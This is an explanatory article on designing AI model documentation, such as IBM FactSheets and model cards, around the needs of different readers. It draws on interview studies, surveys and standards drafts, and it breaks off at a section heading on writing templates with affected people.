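# Consumer-first model documentation: how AI model fact sheets are designed around the needs of their readers

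## What model fact sheets are and why they are written for particular readers

An AI fact sheet documents a machine learning model, or a product that contains one. It records what the model is for, which data its developers trained it on, how they tested it, how well it performed and where it tends to fail. Two well-known forms date from 2018: the FactSheet, from IBM Research, and the model card, from researchers at Google and the University of Toronto.

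People use model fact sheets for different tasks and decisions. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data scientist who wants performance scores, a compliance officer who wants the licence and the origin of the data, and a member of the public who mostly wants to know whether the system's predictions are fair. In consumer-first design, "consumer" means a reader of the documentation, and designers find out what each kind of reader needs to know before deciding what the document should contain.

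### What goes wrong without documentation

Ordinary software usually comes with design documents, flowcharts and test plans, and an engineer can read the code. A trained model comes with much less information about how it works. Its performance in a given setting depends heavily on its training data, and Chmielinski and colleagues point out that models tend to fail silently, appearing to work normally on data quite unlike what they were trained on.

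Face recognition is the standard example. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) note in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that these errors came to light only after companies had put the models into use and the people harmed had spoken up. Customers had almost no way to check for such errors beforehand, because a model's documentation, if it had any, included very little about performance, intended uses or likely pitfalls.

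Poor records also hurt the organisation that builds the model. Development tends to start with quick experiments, many of them dead ends. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) notes that teams rarely write down the decisions they make about training data along the way. Colleagues then have to keep asking for missing information, or they design tests based on wrong assumptions about the data.

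Hospitals, schools and public agencies that use someone else's model may have nobody to ask about it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes such institutions as unable to see a model's risks, how its developer tested it, or what changed between versions. Developers often update a model without updating its documentation.

### The supplier's declaration and the FactSheet

IBM's proposal came first. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in industries such as telecommunications and transport. The supplier uses it to give written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets a stated standard or regulation. The supplier runs the tests itself, and in many cases no law requires it to publish the results. Certification is stricter. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires children's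 products to be tested by a laboratory it accepts.

Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, partly because suppliers and customers still had to work out what belonged in them. They expected market pressure to eventually make FactSheets a practical necessity for suppliers, as happened with the Energy Star efficiency label for appliance makers.

In the 2019 journal version, Arnold and colleagues sort the contents into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and explainability), security against attack, and lineage (the history of the data, versions and training runs). Sample questions include what the supplier intends the output for, whether anyone checked each dataset for bias, and when the models last changed. Suppliers may answer "proprietary" to some of them. They may add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and they must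 issue a new version of it when the service changes.

The obvious weakness of fact sheets is that suppliers evaluate their own models. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers should not choose the measures and test conditions, because they might pick flattering ones. They proposed precisely specified tests that customers could repeat. But they knew of no standard test for some of the properties they cared about, such as how well a model performs when its incoming data drifts away from its training data.

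### The model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a shorter record, one or two pages long, to accompany a trained model. Its distinctive feature is that developers break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups, such as age and gender together. In their sample card for a smile detector, the model was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden that difference.

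A model card has nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, why the developers chose them, any decision thresholds, and the uncertainty in the figures.
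5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the tests, and the reasons for choosing them.
6. Training data: the same detail where the developer can give it, and otherwise at least how the data divides among groups.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developers did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

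Mitchell and colleagues also set out what they expected seven groups of stakeholders to do with a card.

| Reader | Use of the card |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI practitioners | Judge how well the model would suit its intended uses, and track its performance over time |
| Model developers | Compare the model with others of its kind, and make decisions about training their own |
| Software developers | Design products that rely on the model's predictions |
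| Policymakers | Understand how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people |
| Organisations | Decide whether to adopt the technology |
| People with some knowledge of machine learning | Learn their options for fine-tuning the model, combining it with others or adding rules |
| People whom the model affects | Understand how it works, and seek a remedy |

It is hard for a two-page model card to serve all its readers, because a software developer choosing a decision threshold and a person contesting a decision would read the same nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to tailor the sections to the model and its stakeholders, and they left the study of how different readers interpret a card to future work.

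In practice, model cards seem to serve practitioners best. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of popular models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The documentation features most closely tied to popularity were those that help a practitioner understand the model, try it, trace it to related work or code, and cite it. Only 12 of the 18 cards had explicit content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, although intended use is the second section of the original design. The sample is small, but its cards were longer than is typical even for popular models. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites wider studies that found such documentation often inconsistent, incomplete and unclear in purpose.

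### Why FactSheets cover services

A model card describes one trained model. A FactSheet can also describe a service, a function that customers call over the internet without seeing how it is built. For example, a service that turns speech in one language into speech in another may run a speech recogniser, a translation model and a speech synthesiser in sequence.

Arnold and colleagues had three reasons for covering the whole chain. First, developers who build on a service deal only with the service, not with the models inside it. Second, they are usually not data scientists, while the people who made the service mostly are, so the document has to bridge a gap in expertise. Third, the safety of a system can't be inferred from the safety of its components, because safe components can make an unsafe system and a careful designer may be able to build a safe system from unsafe ones.

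The third reason remains valid, but documentation of whole systems still lags. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a proposal for an international documentation standard, and its July draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers only datasets and models. The draft defines a model as just its architecture and parameters, which excludes a separate filter that screens a chatbot's answers, even though the filter helps determine what users see. NIST judges that system-level documentation practice is not yet mature enough to standardise.

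### One label for everyone, or a process for making many

Designers of model fact sheets have to choose between a single standard form and one fitted to its readers. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of research on the subject, lists this trade-off first.

The single form is based on the nutrition label. A shopper can compare two tins of soup because both labels have the same lines in the same order, and Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people choosing an AI model could compare models the same way, on fairness as well as accuracy. Amironesei and Dunietz report that many stakeholders, most notably in industry, told NIST that standardisation would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read documentation. An earlier outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), adds that a standard helps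 organisations without the means to develop their own templates.

IBM used the grocery comparison too, in *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, its 2020 announcement of a public website about FactSheets. But it also warned there that "different users will need different types of information", and by then its researchers had stopped favoring a single form. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) described making FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, from language translation to the prediction of crop yields, and concluded that one size does not fit all. A model validator, who tests a model independently of its developers before deployment, may need details of how they selected and cleaned the data. The business owner who asked for the model wants to know whether it meets the business need, and a regulator may want a report on compliance.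 In some regulated industries a FactSheet may run past a hundred pages, while a start-up selling a simple text-analysis component may need little more than a statement of purpose, inputs and outputs.

A fixed form can even mislead readers. Chmielinski and colleagues contrast software that looks for cancer in scans with a spam filter. Accuracy may be enough to judge the spam filter, but the most important figure for the cancer software is sensitivity, the share of real cancers it catches, because missing a cancer is so harmful. A label with one line for "accuracy" would make the two easy to compare but would give a hospital the wrong figure.

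So IBM proposed to standardise the process of making the document and let the contents vary. This proposal rests on a further observation by Richards and colleagues that people who supply the information struggle to imagine what readers need, and that readers often cannot say what they need until someone takes them through their work step by step. If that is right, a committee drafting a universal form would have the same trouble.

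In *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2021), a revised account of their method, Richards and colleagues report that staff spent up to 24 working hours on a complete FactSheet, about half of it gathering readers' comments and revising. They argue that poor documentation costs more in the long run. This is plausible, but they invented the method and give no measurement of the savings.

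The two camps are closer than this suggests. Richards and colleagues expect standards to emerge and to be useful for some purposes, and IBM's own template for a public model catalogue uses the same ten questions for every model. Michael Hind of IBM and Margaret Mitchell, first author of the model cards proposal, both helped write the CLeAR framework, which recommends a base set of information, including intended use, for everything documented, plus different versions for different audiences. The NIST draft similarly lets "profiles" extend its common templates. The trade-off still remains. Chmielinski and colleagues accept that comparability will sometimes mean leaving out details that one group of readers would have liked, and NIST warns that every extra version adds upkeep.

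What a fact sheet should include depends on what the reader is doing. Someone choosing among forty models needs the same few lines about each, but someone deciding whether to approve a model for a particular hospital needs detail about that use much more than an easy way to compare models.

### The terms and steps of the FactSheets method

In IBM's scheme, a fact is one recorded piece of information about a model or service, such as its purpose, a test score or the source of its training data. A producer is whoever or whatever supplies a fact, such as the data scientist who trained the model or a software tool that logs the score automatically. A template is the list of questions or fields that producers must complete, and a FactSheet is the collection of answers for one model or service. A view presents some or all of those answers, worded and laid out for a particular consumer, such as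 a short table for a reader in a hurry or slides for a review board.

The FactSheet team runs the process. Its members interview consumers and producers, design the template and see the document through seven steps:

1. Know the consumers: find out what information readers need.
2. Know the producers: find out which facts people and tools can supply.
3. Create a template from the answers.
4. Fill in the template within the team, as a first trial.
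5. Have the actual producers create a FactSheet.
6. Evaluate that FactSheet with its consumers.
7. Devise other templates and formats for other audiences and purposes.

Richards and colleagues present the steps as a sequence but found the work highly iterative, especially in organisations new to it. Sections of a template may grow, shrink or disappear once producers try to fill them in at step 5, and step 7 leads back to step 1 with a new group of readers.

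## Finding out what readers in an organisation need

The first step of IBM's method is to interview the people who will use the document. Piorkowski and colleagues found that staff at a healthcare organisation that tried the method most often named this step as the most useful. One who chose it was a data scientist who had first skipped the interviews to save time and then had to rewrite much of his draft.

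The interviews also help the people who write FactSheets. Data scientists at IBM told Richards and colleagues that having a particular reader in mind gave them a sense of purpose and made it easier to decide which facts to document and how to present them.

### The people who handle a model

The business owner first states the model's purpose and decides how to measure its success. The owner may also set limits, such as how much bias is acceptable or which datasets the developers may use. A data scientist then selects and transforms data, tries out algorithms and tunes them until a candidate model meets those requirements. The model validator may test the candidate on different data and may build a "challenge" model to find out whether a simpler, and therefore less risky, model would do the same job. If the validator approves the candidate, an AI operations engineer puts it into production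 and monitors its results. If the results fall short of the owner's requirements, the engineer alerts the others and may send the model back to the data scientist.

US bank regulators describe the validator's work in more detail. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to replace guidance from 2011. Under the new guidance, validators examine a model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep checking it in use. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank with a chatbot has to work out for itself what its validator should look for.

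Organisations divide the work in different ways. IBM's *Planning for AI governance*, a 2025 guide for customers of its governance software, lists six roles, including a risk and compliance manager, who sets the rules for testing fairness or screening out abusive language, and an app developer, who checks the deployed model against those rules. One person may fill several roles, and a whole team may share one. A FactSheet team therefore has to find out who does each job before choosing whom to interview.

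Each of these people reads the document to make a different decision. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed data scientists and researchers who wanted fact sheets to help them understand models they had inherited, compare models, or test a model without its original data. In the healthcare study, readers of finished FactSheets named the facts they still lacked, and their requests closely matched their jobs. The product manager wanted to know which customers already used the model, and the regulatory specialist asked about its known risks. The following summary draws on these answers and IBM's own descriptions of the roles.

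| Role | Decision | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Whether the model meets the business need | Results on the measures chosen at the start |
| Data scientist | Whether to use an inherited model, and how to improve an existing one | Sources, cleaning and limits of the data; past evaluations; customer feedback |
| Model validator | Whether the model may go into production | How the developers selected and cleaned the data and prepared the model's inputs; accuracy and bias |
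| Risk and compliance manager | Which policies and limits apply | Known risks; steps taken to reduce them; how to interpret the scores |
| AI operations engineer | When a model in production needs attention | Current results, and the results the owner expects |
| Software developer | Whether to build the model into a product | Purpose; good and poor conditions for its use; training data; inputs and outputs; test results |
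| Product manager | How to discuss the model with potential customers | Existing deployments and customers; price; the model's maturity |

### Carmen's interview

To illustrate the interview, IBM's researchers use the fictional example of Carmen, a model validator who has to assess a model from Priya, a data scientist. They list fifteen questions about Carmen for the FactSheet team to consider.

Two of them are about what she does now and how a FactSheet would help her do it better. If she builds a challenge model for every candidate, she needs enough detail about Priya's data to train a fair competitor, and an accuracy score alone would be little help. A reader's habits can also change how a fact is written. In the healthcare study, one team condensed its description of the problem the model solves because readers wanted to copy and paste the text when dealing with customers.

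Three more questions cover what Carmen will look for in a FactSheet, which decisions she will make with it, and which facts matter most to her. In the first version of their method, Richards and colleagues worked backwards from the decisions of a software developer browsing IBM's public catalogue of models. The developer first has to decide whether a model suits the planned product, so the template covers the model's purpose, its intended domain, and the conditions in which it does well or badly. A developer who may have to retrain the model needs to know about the training data. The description of inputs and outputs helps the developer judge how much work it would take to connect the model to other software. Carmen has to decide whether to approve Priya's model. If she works at a bank that follows the regulators' guidance, her FactSheet also has to record why Priya chose this design and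 data, because Carmen must judge those choices as well as the results.

Eight questions, more than half the list, are about expertise. Separate questions cover data science in general, the model's algorithm, and the problem domain, such as lending or medicine.

Carmen's knowledge of data science determines which terms need definitions. IBM's FactSheet for a model that finds objects in photographs has a short entry headed "What is a bounding box?", which defines the term as a rectangle marking an object's position. An image specialist can skip the entry, but a less expert reader needs it to follow the description of the model's output.

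The answers to the questions about the algorithm show how much explanation a reader needs of how the model works and what its results mean. The same FactSheet names the model's architecture and links to explanations of its two main parts, which keeps the page short for people who already know them. It also explains the probability threshold, a setting that a newcomer could easily misread. The model reports only objects whose probability is above the threshold, so lowering it makes the model report less probable objects too.

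Readers who know the business well may still be unable to relate it to the model's scores. A business analyst in the healthcare study roughly understood what the scores measured but had to think hard to relate them to the business problem, and asked what a good range and a bad range would be. A fact sheet can help by stating which scores are acceptable for this use. Priya may not be able to write that line on her own, because what is acceptable depends on how much errors harm the business.

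The three are worth asking about separately, because job titles and a single scale from novice to expert both hide important differences. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) make this case in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* for interpretability, the study of how to explain a model's behaviour to people. The label "model consumer", they note, fits both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. Expertise can also carry over from one field to another. Clinicians in one study they cite wanted an introduction to AI, but they already expected imperfect results from their experience with other medical technology. Suresh and colleagues would also ask what a reader knows about the wider social setting. For example, knowing about redlining, the past practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, helps a reader understand a lending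 model's errors, because the practice may have shaped the training data.

IBM's last two questions are whether Carmen is aware of issues of model risk, potential harm and regulatory compliance, and what information she would need to assess them. Richards and colleagues give the example of a city that uses the object-finding model to sort residents' photographs of graffiti, broken glass and open hydrants, and to send out repair crews. An ethics board reviewing the service would want to know whether crowded streets make damage harder to detect, since richer and less crowded areas might then get more repairs. It would also ask about privacy, because the city could probably trace a photograph to the phone's owner. The board's template therefore calls for every possible issue of bias and details of how the service handles data, but only the class of model the service uses.

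The answers to these two questions can be incomplete. If Carmen has never thought about neighbourhoods, she will not ask for results by neighbourhood, and the team will have to learn of that need from somebody else, such as the risk and compliance manager.

### Readers who also supply facts

"Consumer" and "producer" describe what someone is doing with the document at a given moment, and most people involved with a model do both. Priya supplies facts about her model, but she first relies on facts from whoever assembled the training data. Carmen reads Priya's facts, then adds her own test results for the people who make the final deployment decision. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* describes a workflow in which a risk officer may review and approve the model after the validator has tested it, so the officer also reads the validator's findings.

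This lets the FactSheet team ask the same person the questions for consumers and those for producers in one conversation. It also means that one person's missing facts affect what others can contribute, since, as Piorkowski and colleagues note, the quality of people's contributions depends on the quality of the facts they receive. If whoever compiled a set of patient records did not note which hospitals it came from, Priya cannot report this, and Carmen cannot check whether the model suits a different kind of hospital.

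### Designers, whom the early lists left out

The designers who decide what a product's users will see and do are missing from both IBM's four roles and the seven groups of readers in the model card proposal. These designers often have to work with pre-trained models, which another team or company has already built, and they may have no data scientist to ask. *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) examines what designers need from model documentation.

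The researchers interviewed 23 practitioners for about an hour each. Seventeen were designers and the rest were user researchers or product managers. For much of the hour, participants worked on a design task in which they imagined working for a microblogging platform whose users spread misinformation by sharing articles they didn't understand. The company had already paid for a model that summarises an article by picking out three sentences. Participants had up to 25 minutes to devise a feature that used the model, thinking aloud. They received documentation adapted from Microsoft's own for the real model, and 20 articles with the model's summary of each. Afterwards the researchers gave them some design guidance and a list of potential harms, and asked which information had helped and what was missing.

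Liao and colleagues identified four purposes for which the participants wanted to understand the model.

| Purpose | Information they used | Information they still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Generate ideas and discard risky ones | Intended and unintended uses; sample summaries; limitations; harms | Typical patterns in the output; how the model picks sentences |
| Design differently for different conditions | Factors that affect performance; samples of several kinds of article | Training data; results by kind of article; the model's confidence in each output |
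| Tell users about the model's limits | Model description; limitations; harms | Performance; confidence; explanations |
| Negotiate with colleagues on users' behalf | Harms; limitations; design guidance | Whether the team could adapt or improve the model; its algorithm and development |

The second purpose shows how designers respond to a model's limitations. A validator may reject a model because it performs poorly on some kinds of article, but a designer can choose not to use it on those articles. One participant planned to summarise only longer articles. Another wanted to exclude opinion pieces, but had to guess that the model handled them badly because the documentation did not cover them.

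Thirteen participants wanted to know how the model chose its sentences, and twelve asked about the training data. The second figure may be inflated because the documentation in the task left out the training data, and at the end the researchers showed participants a card that listed it and asked whether they wanted such information. The card did not explain the model's choices, so participants' interest in those explanations seems more spontaneous.

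Only five of the 23 felt they understood the model well, and confidence was a poor sign of having looked carefully. Of the six participants with little experience of designing for AI, five did not look through several of the sample summaries, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of those six said they understood the model well, while only two of the 17 did. The groups are small, but the less experienced designers also tended to produce simpler designs, or ideas whose feasibility they had barely explored.

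Most participants understood the words in the documentation but had trouble working out what the facts meant for their own users. No author can anticipate every product that someone might build with a model. Liao and colleagues conclude that designers need to try out a model on their own examples as well as read about it, especially a general-purpose model, which has a much wider range of uses than a summariser. Most participants came from one large technology company and had designed for AI before, so designers elsewhere may struggle more with the documentation itself.

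*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review of five years of studies, cites work in which user experience professionals and programme managers often coordinated efforts to make models transparent. IBM's 2025 list of governance roles still does not include a designer.

### Readers who discover their needs late

Even an interview that takes readers through their work can miss needs that they notice only when they try to use the document.

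Two members of the healthcare teams found it useful to draft a FactSheet before asking readers for comments, because readers could then correct the draft instead of thinking up the content themselves. The finished documents still had gaps. Seven of the ten readers whom Piorkowski and colleagues interviewed named something missing, although they rated the FactSheets highly. The interviewers had asked them to score the document on qualities such as completeness, and to say what was missing wherever they gave less than the top score. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that this exercise may have made readers notice the gaps. Other possible explanations they give are that the teams had consulted readers only about twice on average, and that the teams may have left some facts out on purpose to keep the document short.

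Watching someone work is probably better still. Liao and colleagues built their study around a task because they expected people's information needs to be clearest while they were doing something. If they had only asked whether the documentation was good enough, a disproportionate share of the most satisfied answers would have come from the people who had looked at the fewest examples. A FactSheet team could give Carmen a draft, ask her to go through the approval of a recent model with it, and note each point where she has to stop and look elsewhere.

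IBM advises finding one person in each role, talking with them for thirty minutes, and looking for more people only if something remains unclear. Richards and colleagues also suggest bringing consumers and producers together, since they may quickly agree on which facts are needed and how to supply them with little effort. They report from experience that even one representative for each stage is worthwhile, though they do not compare this with using larger groups.

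This seems like the right way to begin. Thirty minutes allows only two minutes for each of the fifteen questions, but the team will see the same readers again when it has a FactSheet to show them. Relying on one person is a greater risk. A validator who has spent years on credit models cannot tell the team which terms a newly hired colleague would need explained, and that colleague could be unable to use a template based on her answers alone.

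## What readers outside the developer need

A FactSheet team can usually get half an hour with its own organisation's validator. It is much harder to interview a loan officer at another company who will use the model, an applicant who may be refused a loan, or a regulator. Richards and colleagues write that their method applies to all of these readers, but they began evaluating it with three teams inside IBM. Most of the evidence about outside readers comes from other researchers' surveys and interviews.

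### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in 27 countries about generative AI. The respondents were 250 end users, who use such tools in their main role; 94 builders, who develop AI or work on products that contain it; and 56 policymakers, including people who advise on AI policy.

The survey covered 13 transparency features. People may see six of them while using a tool: a label on AI-generated output, a plain-language explanation, an indication of confidence, limits on what the tool is for, citations of sources, and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The other seven concern how a company builds and governs the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results,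 privacy information, and recourse (a way to challenge an answer or report a problem).

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether a generative AI tool they used recently or regularly had that feature. Smith and colleagues converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said yes, leaving out everyone who was unsure.

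Suppose 100 people give a feature an average rating of 4.2, which converts to 80. If 32 say their tool has it, 48 say it does not and 20 are unsure, availability is 32 out of 80, or 40%, and the gap is 40 points. Counting the unsure answers as "no" would reduce availability to 32% and widen the gap to 48 points.

All three groups considered almost everything important, with average scores of 82 to 84. End users put average availability at 47%, policymakers at 60% and builders at 65%. The average gap between importance and availability was about 35 points for end users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders (the paper's text and figures differ slightly). Only 28% of end users said current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

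The gap for indications of confidence was 55 points among end users, 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers. Training data and system prompts were also among the largest gaps in every group. The gap for citations was only 4 points among policymakers, and the gap for privacy information was only 7 among builders, but end users had no gap smaller than 20.

Public documentation had a gap of 38 points among end users, most of whom did not know about its main forms. Only 32% knew of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. The figures were similar for system cards, the long reports that leading developers publish with new models. End users who knew of system cards found them less useful than builders did.

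The survey measured perceived availability, so its gap scores cannot show whether a developer needs to add a feature or only make an existing one easier to find. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end users said they had privacy information, although the two groups may well use the same tools. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know better where to look and how to interpret what they find. The scores are especially uncertain for governance features, as 121 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available.

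The gap is also an average rating minus a percentage of people, so its exact size means little. Comparisons between groups are more informative, but recruitment may have affected them. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through professional networks, which supplied most of the policymakers. People who know researchers in AI transparency are probably more familiar than most with model cards. About two-thirds of all respondents lived in the United States or South Africa.

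### How priorities change with the task

Smith and colleagues also gave each respondent two scenarios and asked which three additions they would find most useful. In the first, which everyone saw, a chatbot answered a question about the location of the magnetic north pole. The second depended on the respondent's group. End users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers asked one about AI transparency standards while preparing a briefing, and builders chose a model for a customer chatbot. The table shows how many people put some of the additions in their top three.

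| Addition | North pole (all 400) | Headache (end users) | Briefing (policymakers) | Choosing a model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Explanation | 74% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Confidence | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| Limits on use | 14% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Training data | 20% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Public documentation | 6% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

Among end users, the share choosing limits on use rose from 12% in the first scenario to 44% in the second. Among builders it rose from 15% to 38%, and the share choosing at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers did not choose governance features more often in the second scenario, perhaps because they were still judging a chatbot's answer rather than deciding on a rule.

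The second scenario changed the stakes, the task and the wording at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. In the north pole scenario, the notice about limits said that the system was for study support and not for final academic claims, while in the headache scenario it told people to consult a medical professional. Some of the increase may have occurred because the headache notice was more useful.

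Even among builders choosing a model, only 12% put a public document about the system's construction, data, limits and risks among their top three (last row of the table). Yet many more chose training data or limits on use, which such a document would contain. People seem to want particular facts when they have a use for them, rather than a link to a long document.

The researchers then invited 20 of the end users to a focus group. In one scenario, a chatbot told a woman who was having a heart attack that her chest pain did not seem to be an emergency. Participants wanted sources, plain explanations, confidence scores and, where the stakes were high, clear limits on use. They asked where their data went and who would hold the company responsible for it. They also wanted to know whether they could trust the company, so better explanations of individual answers would not have satisfied them.

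### People affected by a system

Many people affected by an AI system never use it. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no AI experience, each about one of two systems. The first was an algorithm developed for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, which the agency never put into use. The second was a wristband that detects when an older person falls and also tracks sleep, movement and eating. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers.

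Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question the researcher for 30 minutes. In the first half they asked whatever came to mind. In the second half they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers.

Participants asked most of their questions about training data only after they had seen the list. Unprompted, they more often asked why an institution wanted the system and how people would use it. A counsellor asked whether the algorithm would still leave room for a real conversation with a job-seeker. A job-seeker asked about a right of appeal, and a care worker asked whether the wearer could shower with the wristband on.

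What people asked depended heavily on the system. The employment algorithm accounted for 28 of the 31 questions about which personal characteristics or other inputs the system considered, and the wristband accounted for 30 of the 31 questions about everyday operation. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Eleven of the 12 people who discussed the wristband voted for it, but the employment algorithm received only five of 11 votes.

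A standard model card would leave several of these questions unanswered. It has a section on intended use, but the company that trained the model may not know why an agency bought it or how a job-seeker can appeal. A fact sheet for affected people therefore needs facts from both the developer and the organisation that uses the system.

After getting answers to their questions, nine participants became more confident in their decision, but six felt they understood the system less well. Schmude and colleagues point to earlier research in which people learned more about a system but felt they understood it less, probably because they had become aware of what they didn't know. A FactSheet team that only asks affected readers whether they feel informed could mistake a useful document for a bad one.

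### Lawyers and civil society

Lawyers and advocacy groups often read documentation on other people's behalf to find out what harm a system could do and how to prevent it. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports interviews with 19 such readers, six from law and regulation and 13 from civil society. They described their ideal document, then read a real one while thinking aloud. The documents they could choose from included Google's model cards, Meta's system cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which explain how Microsoft's AI services work and where they may fail.

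The interviewees thought such documents were valuable, but their criticisms amounted to four barriers to protecting people from harm:

1. End users come second. The documents concentrated on datasets and accuracy, while the interviewees cared more about what happens when someone uses the model. One said of face recognition that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another noticed that Meta's card for the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for selecting posts, and suspected that the company had picked harmless ones.
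2. Companies show off their best models. Interviewees expected companies to publish documents for polished, low-risk models and to keep quiet about those that most needed outside criticism. They acknowledged one reason for this, which is that admitting to a known harm can create legal liability.
3. Disclosure takes the place of action. Calls for transparency are politically easy because hardly anyone objects to them. One interviewee read about the limitations of a tool that detects sentiment in text and thought them so serious that listing them was not enough to justify selling it.
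4. Responsibility moves to the user. A Transparency Note opened by discussing the choices that a system's owner can make. To one reader this meant that making smart choices was now the customer's job, when the note should have explained how Microsoft's own choices limited what customers could do.

Asking readers what they need can help with the first barrier, and better wording can help with the fourth. Even an excellent template would do little about the other two, because they depend on which models a company is willing to document and whether anyone can make it fix a problem.

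The interviews are much better evidence of how these readers see companies than of companies' actual motives. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were in the United States. Kawakami and colleagues carried out the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding it. The researchers therefore suspect their sample was more favourable to the industry's efforts than a broader one would have been.

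### Sorting readers by role, purpose or situation

The survey by Smith and colleagues raises doubts about designing a separate document for each role. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy when they used AI tools, and the same people's priorities changed when they faced a different task. Role did make some difference, as policymakers gave higher ratings than the others to training data information, impact reports and independent audits. But the groups differed much more in what they thought was available than in what they considered important.

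One alternative is to sort readers by purpose. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh and colleagues separate what people know from what they need. They list seven objectives for understanding a model, including improving it, complying with regulations, learning how it uses one's data, and contesting a decision. A rejected loan applicant, a lawyer, and an activist may all want to contest a decision. All three need evidence of whether the prediction was reliable and whether the model discriminates, though the lawyer may be able to use a more technical account.

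The situation matters too, as the wristband and the employment algorithm show. In *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation has to suit both the person and the use. They give the example of an executive deciding whether to deploy a model across an organisation, whose needs may not be met by explanations of single predictions. A model card might be more useful for that decision than a breakdown of five predictions.

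The FactSheets method does not rely on job titles alone. Most of its questions about Carmen, the fictional validator, concern her decisions and expertise, and her job title mainly helps the team find her. But the method may still miss what readers need in different situations, because the one person a team interviews in each role may describe only the most familiar part of the job. For example, a policymaker who talks about checking a chatbot's answers for a briefing may never mention what she would need to draft a rule.

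The sensible compromise is to find people by role, then group what they say by the decisions they need to make. A team could ask each person about two or three recent occasions when they needed information about a model, including one with high stakes. If an applicant, a caseworker and a lawyer all describe trying to correct a wrong decision, much of one template can serve all three, with different explanations where their knowledge differs.

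### Users as the starting point

Readers' aims can also conflict. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) notes that a company deploying a system may want people to use it more, while users want to find out whether to trust it. The company also decides what to disclose, so it can deliberately mislead users or overwhelm them, for example by listing technical training settings when they wanted to know what the system does.

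Mei and colleagues therefore propose judging transparency from the user's perspective. Information should be understandable to the person receiving it, in content, style and level of detail. It should also help users understand what they see when using the system, and it should be honest, meaning true, as complete as necessary and free of any intent to deceive. Honesty is important because a clear, pleasant document can also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

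Starting from users could make documentation worse if taken too literally. Carmen needs technical details that would overwhelm most users, and her checks protect them. Smith and colleagues warn against disclosing less because end users are unfamiliar with model cards. They want the same information to reach the public in other forms as well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a tool for reporting test results, does this by offering a plain-language mode and a research mode for the same records. Starting from users is most useful as a way to check whether the people who bear the consequences can find something somewhere in the documentation that helps them decide what to do.

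### Writing the template with affected people

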